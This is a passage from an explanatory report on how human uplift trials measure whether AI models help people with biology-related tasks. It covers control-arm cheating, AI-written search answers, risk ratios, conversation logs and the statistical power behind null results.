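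Participants in both arms rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single language model. Public information also includes videos, so an evaluator who checks a model's answers against a text corpus would miss a video that teaches the same step better.

Researchers also have to enforce the ban on AI in the control arm. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected cheating to be a bigger problem than in a drug trial, because patients usually can't get the drug themselves, whereas anyone can open a chatbot. Cheating by the control arm makes the two arms more alike, so it can hide real uplift. OpenAI had someone watch the experts' screens. Active Site gave participants laptops and phones that blocked AI tools. Only 4 of the 76 people in its control arm later admitted to occasional use, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues could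 see what participants did on the study's platform but couldn't rule out that someone had used a model elsewhere.

### When the search engine is also an AI

Searching the web was already hard to separate from using AI in 2024, when OpenAI had to ban Google's experimental AI answers by name. Zhang and colleagues told participants to use Google's "Web" tab, which omits AI answers, and Active Site blocked those answers at the network level.

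Blocking AI-written search answers for the internet-only group changes what the result means. Suppose that 10% of people can do a task with plain search results, 25% can do it with a search engine that writes AI answers, and 30% can do it with a new chatbot. Compared with plain search, the chatbot's risk ratio is 3, which describes what AI as a whole has added. Compared with the search engine that people actually use, the ratio is 1.2, which describes what this chatbot adds to the AI they already have.

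A trial that blocks all AI comes close to following California's rule that information doesn't count as public just because another model provides it. Blocking AI also keeps the baseline fairly steady from year to year, but makes the trial somewhat less realistic. Paskov and colleagues warn that updating the baseline over time brings back the "boiling frog" problem.

Even if a trial blocks every AI tool, people in the internet-only arm can still read AI-written text, such as blog posts. In a trial next year, they will have access to more of it than Active Site's participants did in 2025, so identical rules won't produce an identical baseline.

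### Which answer made the difference

A trial measures the benefit of a model combining scattered facts, which most text-based tests don't. Suppose researchers ask 200 museum volunteers which solvent removes varnish V without harming pigment P, and the two facts they need are on separate web pages. If 10 of the 100 volunteers with only the internet find the answer, and 30 of the 100 with a chatbot do, the chatbot group is three times as likely to succeed, a risk ratio of 3. The ratio depends only on how many volunteers in each group find the answer, regardless of whether the facts were public or how the chatbot phrased its reply.

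But the trial can't show how the chatbot helped. It may have put the two facts together, or it may only have mentioned that pigments can be sensitive, after which the volunteers found the second page themselves. It may also have steered them away from a wrong solvent or kept them from giving up. The researchers randomly assigned access to the chatbot, not individual replies, so the comparison covers everything the chatbot did during the session.

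Records of the conversations can help show how a model affected people's results. Rodriguez and colleagues used them to find where bad advice misled people. Zhang and colleagues compared what participants valued with what seemed to improve their answers. Participants most often named explanations as the most useful kind of help (35%), followed by finding information (25%), and only 12% named spotting errors. But access to models increased the correction of major errors and had no clear effect on how often people explained things or did research independently. Zhang and colleagues therefore think correcting errors may explain more of the uplift.

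This kind of evidence is much weaker than the trial itself because people choose when to ask for help. They may ask most when they are stuck, which can make useful answers look harmful. The design problem where everyone received the key paper comes closer to an experiment on a single source of help, and it suggests that finding information is the explanation instead. Both explanations could be right, since the tasks were different.

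### What a null result can rule out

Hong and colleagues' trial found no significant difference between the arms, but it could have missed a real one. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the model arm would complete the core tasks, and forecasters asked beforehand expected 12.0% and 27.0%. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

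The interval around the pooled estimate makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models multiplied novices' success on a typical task by more than about 2.6. This counts against claims that those models could turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but the models may still have increased novices' success by half or even doubled it.

The result also applies only to the conditions of the trial. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials to choose from, but couldn't study at home. People with a different background or more practice with chatbots might have done better. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues points out that finding no uplift on one route to a harmful outcome doesn't rule it out on others. Another warns that repeating the trial with the same people six months later would give a different result, because they would have become more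 used to AI.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, compares the laboratory trial with the Scale AI study and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. Both results fit that suggestion, but the gap between 1.42 and 4.16 doesn't measure the difference between digital and physical work. The studies also differed in their participants, time limits and definitions of success, and one figure is a risk ratio while the other is an odds ratio.

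Even an exact figure for uplift would leave the marginal risk uncertain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what it would mean if a future version of the laboratory trial found that models made novices five times as successful. The forecasters associated that result with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.
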